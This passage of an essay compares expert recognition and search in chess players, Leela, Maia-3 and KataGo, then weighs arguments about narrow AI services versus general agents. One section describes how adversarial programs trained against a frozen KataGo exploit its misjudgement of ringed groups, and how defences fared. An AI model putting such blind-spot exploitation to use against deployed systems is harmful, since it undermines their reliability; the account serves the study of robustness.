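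Cruz acknowledges that he can't tell whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Van Opheusden and colleagues had a similar problem with human players, because a learned pattern could be mistaken for a deeper search. Leela could have stored the knight sacrifice and the rook move as a single sequence, and a probe would still find the rook's square.

The attention heads are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, in which Leela stores each line as a unit. A network that did this wouldn't need parts that trace where a rook can go from a square it hasn't reached yet, or that handle the same arrangement at different points in a line. Leela seems to assemble at least some lines from reusable steps. But these steps are learned responses to arrangements of squares, so it isn't wrong to call them "pattern matching".

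### Right answers that the last layers override

The network may find the right move and still not play it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines which move T82 would choose if it stopped early, by blanking out the contributions of all later layers and applying the network's usual output step to what remains. In one puzzle, the top move changed from a queen move to greedy captures, then to checks, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice.

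Each of these early-stopping versions played in a tournament. The version that used only the input was rated 351. Those that stopped at the middle layers were rated around 1000, the one that stopped just before the last layer 1670, and the complete network 2268. Ratings therefore rose slowly through the middle layers and very quickly near the end.

Yet the researchers found 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles, in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output did not. They selected these using much the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues. The right move usually began a line that gave up material, and about two-thirds of the time the network replaced it with a quiet move. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move the network chose.

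The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on the forgotten puzzles to check whether look-ahead had failed and the middle layers were right by luck. The third move's square was again unusually important, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. In one example, the right move's final probability was only 5.8%. Cutting the connection from the third move's square to the first move's square reduced this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still supporting the right move even though the network didn't choose it.

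The researchers suspected that the late layers favour safe play. They measured how the moves preferred at each layer affected properties such as king safety, and found that later layers put more weight on safety and less on attack. To counteract this, they shifted the activations just before the last layer in a direction that reduced how much weight the network gave the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which they had used to choose the direction or strength of the shift.

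This shows that the network could still find the right moves, but it is weaker evidence about why the network rejected them. Puzzles usually reward bold moves, so anything that makes the network play more boldly should help it solve more of them. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering recovered 62.4% of the forgotten ones. It also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so it was not restoring an earlier answer there. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had been getting right. The difference between 62.4% and 34.4% still supports the researchers' explanation, since a general push towards attack should have helped less with the puzzles the network had already solved internally.

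The last layer makes the network stronger overall, by about 600 points compared with the version that stops one layer earlier. A bias towards safety probably helps in ordinary games, where most sacrifices lose, but does harm in the rare positions where a sacrifice wins. Human players can also miss a better move because a familiar one distracts them.

The training method doesn't cause these mistakes. The search that produces Leela's training targets devoted an average of 93.1% of its simulations to the right move when the researchers ran it on the forgotten puzzles. The full engine also recovers the solutions if it searches for long enough. Part of the 566-point gain from search may come from correcting the network's first choice when the network's own look-ahead had already found a better move.

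### Higher skill settings and deeper layers

Maia-3 allows a different kind of test because its input includes a rating, which a researcher can raise from a beginner's to a strong player's without changing the network or the position. Litman ran this test in September 2026 on an eight-layer version of Maia-3 with 23 million parameters (*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*).

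Litman removed each of the 128 attention heads in turn and measured how much this changed the network's score for a given move. He then calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered:

average depth = Σ(layer × effect) / Σ(effect)

Suppose that removing a head in layer 2 changes the score by 0.5 and removing one in layer 5 changes it by 1. If no other head matters, the average depth is (2 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 1.5, or 4.

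He concentrated on forks, moves that attack two pieces at once, in this case the king and queen. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth for knight forks increased by 0.88 layers. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it increased by 0.52 to 0.55 layers. One head in an early layer contributed about the same amount at every rating, while heads in later layers contributed more as the rating rose.

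Litman compares this with van Opheusden's finding that people plan further ahead as they gain experience. But a shift to later layers doesn't necessarily mean looking more moves ahead. If the shift reflected longer calculation, it should be larger for a checkmate in three than for a checkmate in one, and it wasn't. Quiet moves and blunders shifted too, though less than forks. About half of the shift for knight forks occurred between ratings of 700 and 1000, where players are still learning not to leave pieces undefended.

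A more modest interpretation is that predicting better players' moves takes more processing, of whatever kind. Monroe and colleagues found that making Maia-3 larger improved its predictions much more for strong players than for weak ones, which is consistent with this. Litman's paper has one author and mostly concerns one network, but the shift appeared at every step of the rating scale for all four types of fork.

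Nobody has yet shown that Maia-3 looks ahead as Leela does. Carlson's Matilda experiments use Maia-3 to represent recognition, so if it does look ahead, the recognition component would already include some calculation before an engine is added.

### Recognition that contains look-ahead

In some positions, Leela's policy network does what amounts to a short search, in which the consequences of a later move affect the choice of an earlier one. From outside, the network looks like pure recognition because it chooses every move in one pass through the same 15 layers, and the search happens within that pass.

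"Recognition" can therefore describe outward behaviour, choosing quickly and with a fixed amount of effort, or an internal process, retrieving a stored answer. The two usually occur together but don't have to. The ratings of searchless networks are evidence only about the behaviour, as are the moves that a grandmaster finds in a second. Leela shows that a system can choose at once and still have looked ahead, though it doesn't show that human brains look ahead in this way.

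Unlike an ordinary search, a single pass can't go on for longer when a position is difficult. Leela's network uses the same 15 layers for a simple recapture as for a complicated attack. A search can follow a promising line further, find that it fails and try something else, and the 566-point difference shows how much this improves play.

Leela's look-ahead also applies only to chess. Its knight heads follow the knight's move, and nothing suggests that they could adapt if someone changed the rule, whereas people could adapt after a sentence of explanation. Leela has learned some step-by-step inference, which is often taken as a sign of general cognition, while learning nothing except chess.

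## When familiar patterns mislead experts and programs

Leela's network sometimes computes the winning move, but its last layers override it in favour of a safer one. Similarly, a familiar solution can stop people from seeing a better one. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

Abraham Luchins showed in 1942 that a familiar method can keep people from seeing a simpler one, using problems about water jugs described in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014). In one, people had to measure out 100 units using jugs that held 21, 127 and 3. The answer is to fill the largest jug, pour off 21 and pour off 3 twice. After several more problems like this, Luchins asked for 20 units from jugs that held 23, 49 and 3. Pouring 3 out of 23 is enough, but many people still used the long method (49 − 23 − 3 − 3). When he set a problem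 that only a short method could solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long method first.

Those last figures come from *Inflexibility of experts* by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), who asked whether the same thing happens to people with years of experience. If it does, stored patterns have a drawback as well as a benefit.

### Two ways to checkmate

In one experiment, chess players saw a position with two forced wins. One was the smothered mate, which every young player learns. White gives up the queen, forcing a black rook to capture it and block the king's escape, then checkmates with a knight. This takes five moves, while the other win takes only three but is less familiar. Both begin with the same queen check, so a player has to spot the shorter win while imagining the position after that check.

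The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Anyone who missed it then got a control position with one black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the three-move win.

All 34 players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a quicker win. All six grandmasters found the quicker win, along with three of the six international masters and two of the 11 masters. None of the 11 candidate masters, who are rated between 2000 and 2200, found it. Everyone who missed it did find the quicker win in the control position.

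To put a size on the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave the control position to weaker players who hadn't seen the original. They also ran a second experiment with four other positions, in which the two solutions start with different moves and the instruction was simply to find the best one. The table gives the percentage who found the better solution:

| | Stronger players, familiar solution available | Weaker players, familiar solution removed |
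|---|---|---|
| Two checkmates | International masters: 50% | Class A: 63% |
| | Masters: 18% | Class B: 13% |
| | Candidate masters: 0% | Class C: 0% |
| Four other positions | International masters and grandmasters: 92% | Class A: 91% |
| | Masters: 69% | Class B: 66% |
| | Candidate masters: 35% | Class C: 47% |

The two groups in each row are about three standard deviations apart in strength, or 600 Elo points. By the Elo formula, the weaker player would score about 3% on average against the stronger one. Twelve other experts looked at both checkmates and predicted that 74% of masters would find the shorter one, but only 18% did.

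The 600-point figure is rough because each weaker group had only eight players. The match at 0% is uninformative because people far weaker than Class C would also have scored 0%.

A bigger problem is that some players may have stopped too soon. The candidate masters looked for a shorter win for a median of 8 seconds, yet they took two minutes on average to find it on the control position. Someone who already has a forced checkmate has less reason to keep searching than someone who hasn't found one. So the 600 points probably reflect both blocked thinking and early stopping.

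### Where the players looked

In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) recorded the eye movements of chess players who had found one solution and said they were looking for a better one. The players kept looking back at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had, which suggests that stopping the search early isn't the whole explanation for why they miss better solutions.

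The five players who saw the position with two checkmates insisted, after an average of 37 seconds, that the smothered mate was the fastest. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a comparable group took about as long to find the three-move win in the control position. The first group therefore had enough time but spent little of it looking at the right squares. The players with the control position also looked at the smothered mate at first but moved on when they saw that it didn't work.

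The eye-movement recordings show that the players' own reports were wrong. This is a problem for think-aloud studies like de Groot's, since a player who sincerely says he is considering alternatives may be going over the same idea again. The recordings can't prove that misdirected attention caused the players' failure, because people look at what they are already thinking about.

Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold repeated the work with 17 experts and 17 novices, as Bilalić and McLeod recount. When the familiar move was good but not the best, both experts and novices tended to keep looking at it. When it was an obvious blunder, all the experts and most of the novices found the alternative. A familiar idea seems most likely to mislead when it works fairly well, because nothing goes wrong to make people look for a better one.

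### Why the strongest players resisted

In these experiments, grandmasters were the least set in their ways, even though they had practised the most. They weren't more patient than the other players. In the experiment with two checkmates, they found the shorter win after a median of 7 seconds, while the players who failed to find it gave up after 8 or 9.

In three of the four other positions, some players saw the best move immediately, and stronger players did so more often. The strongest players were also more likely to find it later if they missed it at first. International masters and grandmasters did so in 11 of 12 such cases, masters in 13 of 24 and candidate masters in 11 of 32.

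Bilalić and colleagues explain this with template theory. Stronger players have stored more patterns and distinguish between them more finely, so even a rare solution comes to mind within a few seconds. The results also fit the simpler idea that grandmasters calculate faster, since a three-move checkmate is short enough for a grandmaster to work out in 7 seconds.

Search played a larger role in a third experiment. The researchers recruited 12 players who all specialised in the same opening (a standard way of starting the game) and showed them three positions from it. In the first, Black's best plan starts with a pawn advance. In the second, a white bishop stands on a different square and the advance fails, as these players knew. In the third, the bishop is on that same square, but a white knight has also moved and the advance works again. Four of the five grandmasters found it and none of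 the seven weaker players did. Most players mentioned the advance and rejected it. A familiar reason for ruling out the plan misled them, and the grandmasters who succeeded did so by re-examining it.

Familiar patterns can mislead even international masters and grandmasters. In one of the tactical positions, where the familiar move loses by force, three of the 12 players at this level missed the best move.

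Firefighters show signs of the same pattern. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study in which expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the context the researchers gave. Only the most senior expert solved the problem that confused the rest.

All of this is flexibility within a specialism. Nobody in these experiments tested whether a grandmaster is any harder to fool with water jugs.

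### Experts outside their own openings

If resistance comes from knowledge, it should weaken when experts face unfamiliar positions, even within chess. *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009) compares expert players of similar strength who specialise in different openings. The players recalled positions and solved problems from their own openings and from openings they did not specialise in. In their own openings, they did about as well as players 200 Elo points (one standard deviation) stronger.

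In their own openings, they also considered fewer possibilities but looked further ahead than they did in other openings. This fits Gobet's suggestion that familiar patterns make it easier to look further ahead.

The study also helps address a weakness of the recall experiments, in which nobody had to find a move. Familiarity improved memory and problem-solving by similar amounts in the same people. This doesn't prove that the remembered patterns produced the better moves, because specialists have also studied the plans that go with their openings. But it shows that a good part of an expert's performance depends on experience with a particular kind of position.

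Some of that experience is plain memorisation. *Measuring chess experts' single-use sequence knowledge* analyses 76,562 games from 2008 to see how long players stuck to known opening sequences. Stronger players knew more of the moves.

Chess960 removes the advantage of memorised openings by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns before each game. If memorised openings explain much of the difference between players, ordinary ratings should predict results less well in Chess960 than in normal chess. Players could still use other familiar patterns, though, because Chess960 games, unlike the random positions in recall experiments, soon produce ordinary pawn chains and castled kings.

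### Circular groups in Go

Go programs have a more serious weakness than the one grandmasters showed in these experiments. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a connected group by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

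Their attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could therefore find moves that KataGo answers badly, even if any other opponent would punish them.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang's team fixed this with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass, then trained another attacker against the patched version.

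The new attacker got KataGo to form a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then captured the whole ring. KataGo failed to save it, although the danger would have been clear to a human player. The attacker's results depended on how many "visits" KataGo had per move, which are much the same as the simulations in Leela's search:

| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
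| None | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 95.7% |
| 10 million visits | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most of its games with about 2,400 times as many visits. The last row is for the version without the passing rule, which was about equally strong.

That is probably because the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network rates a ring as safe until capture is imminent, most lines of search will end in the same error. Search could recover Leela's overridden solutions because the value output nearly always favoured them.

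The attacking program plays Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beats a program that beats professionals. Its method also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use the method without a computer's help.

### Three defences

The obvious remedy is to train on the positions that cause trouble. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The new versions of KataGo defended well against the original attacker.

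In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against these versions. They also tried a more thorough defence, in which KataGo and an attacker were trained in turn over nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

| Defended program | New attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
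|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by the ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

KataGo made a new kind of mistake when it gave up two stones. It needed to capture one back, but couldn't because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier position. KataGo had trained under that rule, and its network even receives a signal marking the moves the rule forbids.

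After each of the nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat the attacker it had just practised against more than 95% of the time, given enough search. But its defence didn't generalise well to rings of a different size or with different stones inside. Tseng and colleagues say people find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The attacker in the last row took less than 5% as much computation to train as the program it beat.

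The defences helped somewhat. At 65,536 visits, the attackers won 56% and 42% of their games, compared with 72% for the original attacker against an undefended KataGo that searched far more. Even at the lower rate, the defended program was still not very reliable, since it lost about four games in ten to a program any amateur can beat.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its analysis from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it seemed possible that this design has trouble with large rings. As a last defence, Tseng's team trained a transformer to professional level instead, but ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect that the cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never face attacks on its rings, so its training does little to teach it how to judge them.

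### Correcting the mistake

The chess players and KataGo seem to have failed for different reasons. The players were able to find the three-move checkmate, as they showed once a bishop had moved, but KataGo had no reliable way of judging rings. Leela's overridden solutions match the Einstellung effect more closely than KataGo's failure does.

In both cases, searching longer helped less than it should have because the knowledge that caused the mistake also guided the search. The players' eyes went back to the smothered mate, and KataGo's search kept using a network that misevaluated the ring.

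Human experts may also have weaknesses as bad as KataGo's, but these would be harder to find. Researchers cannot make a fixed copy of a grandmaster, play against it until something works, and then use the same trick a thousand times. If they could, they might well find some strange ways to win. A real grandmaster would notice the trick after a game or two and change something, and this ability to adapt might count as evidence of general cognition.

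Tseng and colleagues write that people can understand the attack on rings in Go and easily tell novices how to defend against it. This is very plausible, since the advice amounts to "watch out for your ring being surrounded". But it is the judgement of people who know the game, and they don't cite an experiment that tested how many novices defended correctly after getting this advice.

When Bilalić and McLeod told chess players that the quick checkmate had also been available in the earlier position, one replied, "No, it is impossible," and insisted that it must have been a different problem. Players who had got stuck on the earlier position took 78 seconds to find the three-move win in the control position, about twice as long as players who hadn't seen the earlier one.

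In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma came closer to testing whether players can correct such mistakes. He gave 12 players a position with a smothered mate and two shorter wins, and ten missed both shorter wins. Half the players then practised problems that used one of the shorter wins, and half practised the other. When they saw the original position again, both groups found the win they had practised and missed the other one. They had corrected the mistake, but only by replacing one familiar solution with another. KataGo's training against particular rings had a similar result.

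Saariluoma's players learned from examples and never got an explanation, but people can also learn from a single sentence. A Go novice who is told that rings of stones can be captured has to understand the warning and apply it to shapes they haven't seen, which looks like general cognition. KataGo had many examples and still handled new rings badly.

But the comparison isn't quite fair to KataGo, because a frozen program can't learn. Its developers have to do the learning, and sometimes they can do it quickly. Once Wang's team understood the passing trick, they wrote a rule that stopped it, and the patched program played about as well as before. Repairing the program took the researchers' general cognition, but KataGo needed none to follow the rule. The three defences against rings relied on more training or a new network, so they don't show whether a hand-written rule could have worked against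 rings too.

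## What the cases share, and the argument about AI services

The table compares the main cases. "Search" includes imagining an action before taking it.

| Case | What it recognises | What search adds | Feedback | Source of the patterns | What carries over | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess masters | Arrangements of pieces | Fewer blunders | Clear results, and games to analyse afterwards | Years of play and study | Part of it to other openings; little firm evidence beyond chess | A familiar idea hides a better one |
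| Four-in-a-row players | Lines close to completion | About 36 of the 90 Elo points they gained | A result after every short game | A few hours of play | Not tested | Overlooked threats |
| Fire commanders | Types of fire | A check on the first idea | Quick but incomplete | Years of fires | Not tested | Nothing matches an unfamiliar fire |
| S.F., the digit memoriser | Digits that make running times | Not tested | Immediate and exact | A code he invented | Nothing to letters | Some digits fit no code |
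| Pigeons | Types of breast tissue | Not tested | Food for each right answer | Images with known diagnoses | New tissue images, but not new masses on mammograms | Memorising the images |
| Leela's policy network | Strong moves and some short lines | About 566 Elo points | A search result for each training position | Self-play with search | Nothing known outside chess | Safe moves override winning sacrifices |
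| KataGo | Strong moves and safe groups | Some protection against ring attacks | The result of each practice game | Self-play with search | Little from one kind of ring to another | It misjudges rings |

Where researchers tested whether a skill carries over to other tasks, it didn't carry far. But nobody tested this for the fire commanders, the only case about ordinary professional work.

The cases show two kinds of failure. Sometimes no pattern matches, as at the oil pumping station, and the experts know they need help. In other cases, such as KataGo's rings and the familiar checkmate, the wrong pattern matches. A wrong match is more worrying in an automated service, because nobody has a reason to ask for help.

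The fifth column matters most for AI. Some of these stores of patterns came from search, some from people who already knew the answers, and one from a code that a student invented, so recognition alone didn't produce any of them.

### The argument by premises

Someone who believes that specialised AI can go a long way might argue as follows:

1. Much elite performance is recognition.
2. Recognition is tied to its domain.
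3. Machines can acquire larger libraries of patterns than people can.
4. So an AI service can be superhuman at a task without general cognition.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because the premise covers much of what experts do but not all of it, and they may need general cognition for the rest. Chess engines have already shown that specialised AI can match experts at chess, so the argument is only of interest for other kinds of work.

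### Is it mostly recognition?

Recent chess research gives the first premise less support than its volume suggests. Of the 84 groups of studies that Ciancarini and Pareschi sorted, 63 examine which move a player or program selects, 24 examine calculation, and only 17 examine longer-term planning (a group could count under several headings). Three of the 38 groups that involve human players examine planning. Nobody independently reclassified the whole collection, so the exact counts depend on the researchers' judgement, but only a lot of misclassification could account for the gap between 63 and 17. Studies of which move was chosen don't by themselves show how much of the choice was recognition.

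Search certainly adds strength at the highest level of play. This barely weakens the argument, because search within one domain isn't general cognition either, as Stockfish shows. The first premise could be changed to "recognition plus search within the domain", and the rest of the argument could stay the same.

However, that kind of search depends on something like the rules of chess, and only some other fields have a substitute. Drexler sketches a design system for engineers that repeatedly generates candidate designs, simulates each one and scores it against the client's requirements. Where the physics is well understood, a simulator can serve the same purpose as the rules of chess. Nobody has a comparable simulator for predicting what happens when a company merges two hostile departments.

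Even in the engineering case, the sketch includes a component that talks to the client and turns a vague wish into a formal specification. This requires understanding what people mean, which may take far more general ability than the search does.

A harder problem is that every human expert also has a general mind, so studies of experts can't isolate what the general mind contributes. Advanced chess, in which people play with a computer's help, offers a rough way around this. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes how the human share of the work shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, people left most of the play to the programs and chose among their suggestions. From around 2007, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse. People now contribute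 mainly by preparing openings.

Adding a general mind to a narrow chess program helped at first but eventually did harm, at least during the game. Branwen's account is a short history rather than a measurement. The comparison also requires a strong enough narrow program, and fire command has none, so the contribution of the commander's general mind is still unknown.

### How wide is a domain?

The second premise seems safe for chess and digit lists but much less safe for language. Drexler discusses a Google system in which one network translated between 12 pairs of languages. It used no more parameters than a network for a single pair and did nearly as well. Researchers found that the network's internal representations of sentences with the same meaning were close together, whichever languages were involved. The network had apparently learned patterns of meaning, which can concern any subject.

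The subjects also overlap. Drexler expected a module for translating chemistry textbooks to benefit from models trained on mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry to benefit from models trained on both chemistry and history. He therefore thought the best boundaries between modules would be soft.

Calling all of written language a domain would make the premise true, but it would no longer support the conclusion. A system that recognises patterns in everything people write about isn't narrow in any useful sense.

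Drexler doesn't need the premise, since his translation service is limited by its task, however broad its knowledge. But his example therefore supports only the idea of a service that does nothing but translate, not one that would be incapable of anything else. People who find narrow AI reassuring often have the second kind in mind.

Broad knowledge also differs from general cognition. A frozen translation system might handle texts on football and molecular biology but be unable to learn a new board game. The four-step argument omits this middle category of systems with broad knowledge but limited ability to learn.

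### Larger libraries, and who fills them

The third premise is plainly true in chess, where Ruoss's network learned from 530 million positions. Machines can also pool what they learn. Drexler gives the example of self-driving cars, whose developers combine the experience of many vehicles. One car's mistake can then improve them all, whereas a human driver learns mostly from their own mistakes.

Finding material to fill the library is difficult. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with Drexler, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo suggests that a system might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace them in most cases, without understanding the law as people do. But those documents exist because lawyers and judges reasoned about the cases. When parliament passes a new statute, somebody has to write the first arguments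 about it before the service has anything to imitate.

Programs can learn chess and Go through self-play, without human examples, because the rules determine who has won. A legal program could argue against a copy of itself, but somebody would still have to judge the arguments.

The reply is that the reasoning doesn't have to happen inside the service. A few people, or a few very capable AI systems, could work out what the new statute means, and thousands of cheap services could learn from the result. I think this mostly succeeds as a defence of the individual service. But it still requires general cognition to exist somewhere, and the services will need it again whenever the law changes.

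Research, management and strategy may not meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions of stable cues and good feedback. A merger can take years to succeed or fail, and by then many other things have affected the result. If nothing visible at the start predicts the outcome, learning from more past mergers won't improve predictions.

If the cues are merely weak, the size of the library matters a great deal. Suppose that plans with a certain feature succeed 52% of the time, when 50% would mean that the feature makes no difference. In *n* cases, the standard error of the observed success rate is about 0.5/√*n*. For the two-point difference to be twice the standard error,

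0.5/√n = 0.01, so n = 2,500

A manager who judges 20 such plans a year would need 125 years to notice the connection. A system with the records of 500 similar companies would receive 10,000 plans in one year, so it could learn something in an environment where a person sees too few cases to learn anything.

This calculation assumes that the feature means the same thing in every company and will still mean it next year. Neither assumption is safe in business strategy, because competitors who spot a winning feature will copy it. Research tasks vary more in how quickly results can be judged. A computer can check a formal proof at once, so a program can practise proving theorems much as it practises Go, but it may take decades to become clear whether a theorem was worth proving.

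### Cases outside the library

No library covers everything. Drexler addresses this by picturing all possible tasks as points in a space, with similar tasks close together. Each service covers a region of the space, like a tile on a floor, and broader services cover larger regions. To find the right service, a system could turn descriptions of the task and of every service into lists of numbers, then pick the service that most closely matches the task. Online shops already match customers to products this way.

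Some tasks will fall into gaps between the tiles. For those, he proposes a second layer of systems that train a new service on demand. When ordinary training isn't enough, a third layer does AI research to find new designs and training methods. Each layer can handle more tasks than the one before it but takes longer and costs more.

Training a new service would take too long for some jobs, such as fighting a fire. A more basic problem is that the system may match a task to the wrong service. The scheme works when a task visibly falls into a gap between services, as the oil fire did. KataGo's rings look like ordinary Go positions, well within an existing service's coverage, so a system that picks the closest service would pick KataGo.

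Drexler also accepts that the services together amount to general artificial intelligence, though not to a single agent. So if his scheme works, the conclusion of the four-step argument holds for each service but not for the whole arrangement.

How much do unfamiliar cases matter in practice? Suppose a service decides correctly in 95% of familiar cases and 40% of unfamiliar ones, while a human expert manages 90% and 80%. If *u* is the share of unfamiliar cases, the two are equally good when

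5(1 − u) = 40u, so u ≈ 11%

Below that share, the service makes fewer mistakes overall. Only one of the 32 incidents in Klein's study, or about 3%, was unlike anything the local crews had faced, even though his team had asked for difficult incidents. At that rate, the service would make fewer mistakes by a comfortable margin on these invented figures.

But if a mistake in an unfamiliar case does ten times as much damage as one in a familiar case, the break-even share falls to about 1.2%, and the human expert does better. A service can therefore be superhuman on average and still be the wrong choice to leave in charge.

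### One system or many

Ngo agrees with Drexler about the near future. He expects AI services to replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that can do nearly everything. His doubts are about what happens later, and they don't depend on how human experts think.

One of them is that many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts. To write his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas that kept changing as he wrote. He can't see how a service that understands ideas would pass that impression to a service that writes essays.

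He also points out that people use much the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If a hundred services all need those faculties, it would be more efficient to build them once, in one system. It would be more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do, but such a system would hardly be a service in Drexler's sense.

Drexler's report contains some evidence on the other side. It describes a translation system that contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a component that sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of them. The experts started out alike but came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training, even though translating a sentence looks like a task that can't be divided.

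This shows that specialisation can arise without planning, but it supports Drexler less than it seems to, because the experts' specialities were too peculiar for any customer to want. Ngo doesn't object to modules as such, but he thinks modules whose roles people can specify, or even understand, will lose to those whose roles emerge from training. It's hard to treat a module as a bounded service if nobody can say what it's for. Otherwise, as Ngo remarks, one could call each lobe of the brain a service.

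Somebody also has to combine the services, and Ngo expects that an overseer able to do this for any new task would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to follow plans over long periods. He guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement is about how well such a system would compete. The evidence from chess and firefighting can't settle that disagreement, because nobody in those studies had to assemble a team of narrow experts for an unfamiliar job.

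Branwen's essay draws a different distinction, between a "tool AI", which only gives information for people to act on, such as a route on a map, and an "agent AI", which acts by itself. He argues that agents will win commercially because people slow things down. If human review takes up half the time of a process, improving the AI can never make the process more than twice as fast.

He also thinks agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so with enough training it should at least match a tool. It can also learn which examples to study and how long to work on each problem.

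An agent can act on its own computation without broad knowledge. A chess engine does this when it chooses how long to search for each move, and it can only play chess. So Branwen could be right about agents even if every successful agent turned out to be narrow. But at the far end of his list, an agent looks things up on the internet or designs its own experiments, and choosing well among such varied actions probably takes a good deal of general knowledge.

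The economist Robin Hanson, whose view is closer to Drexler's, has argued that complex systems owe more to many useful details than to a clever overall design, which would make AI the sum of many separate tools. In *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), he recalls that Marx and Engels expected each industry to fall to a monopolist and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms. The comparison suggests that people who expect one AI system to take over every task could be making a similar mistake.

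"Lumpy" progress comes in a few big jumps rather than many small steps. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson thinks AI progress is unlikely to be lumpy enough for human-level systems to arrive without much warning. This claim is about the pace of progress, so it could be true even if the end product were a single general system. The analogy with Marx also has a limit. Firms find it hard to merge because large organisations are hard to run, but a developer adding a skill to a model may not face the same difficulty.

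### What general-purpose models show

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, says the report left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for every task in the economy. The essay argues that he neglected foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many uses. A commenter on the essay went further and saw a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unit.

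Drexler had argued in his report that putting every ability into one system would only hide the complexity. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he accepted that language models had weakened this argument "significantly (but not decisively)". He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents are more valuable than teams of task-focused ones. He added that a specialised version of a broad model can be cheaper, more reliable and better at its task.

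As of late 2026, general-purpose models lead in many fields. This is strong evidence against the idea that specialised systems always win, and it makes Ngo's point about shared faculties look more plausible than it did in 2019. Their lead doesn't show that the tasks require generality. A general model might lead because it received most of the money and computing power, or because text about one subject helps a network learn the language of another. Either could be true even if a much smaller system could do the task equally well.

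Chess programs play at grandmaster level without a general mind. Someone who had seen only human players might have concluded that grandmaster chess requires a general mind, since every grandmaster had one. Someone who sees only general-purpose models at the top of a field could make the same mistake about that field.

Tests on unfamiliar material come closer to the question. ARC-AGI-3, for example, gives AI systems games that are new to them, so they can't rely on a library of those games. Doing well takes at least some of the ability that Leela and KataGo lack. Developers can still give a model a head start by training it on similar games, just as knowing tic-tac-toe helps people play its variations. The test also requires flexibility by design, so success can show that a machine has this ability but not that an AI translator or radiologist's assistant needs it.

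A more direct test would start with a general model that leads at some task. Researchers would train a small network to copy its answers on that task, then compare the two on ordinary and unusual cases. If the small network did as well on both, generality would have been necessary only for building the service. If it did worse only on the unusual cases, those would be the cases where generality matters.

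Ruoss's chess network is a version of this experiment, with Stockfish as the teacher. The network lacked Stockfish's search through chess moves, so the result gives no evidence of how much a copy would lose if its teacher's advantage were general cognition.
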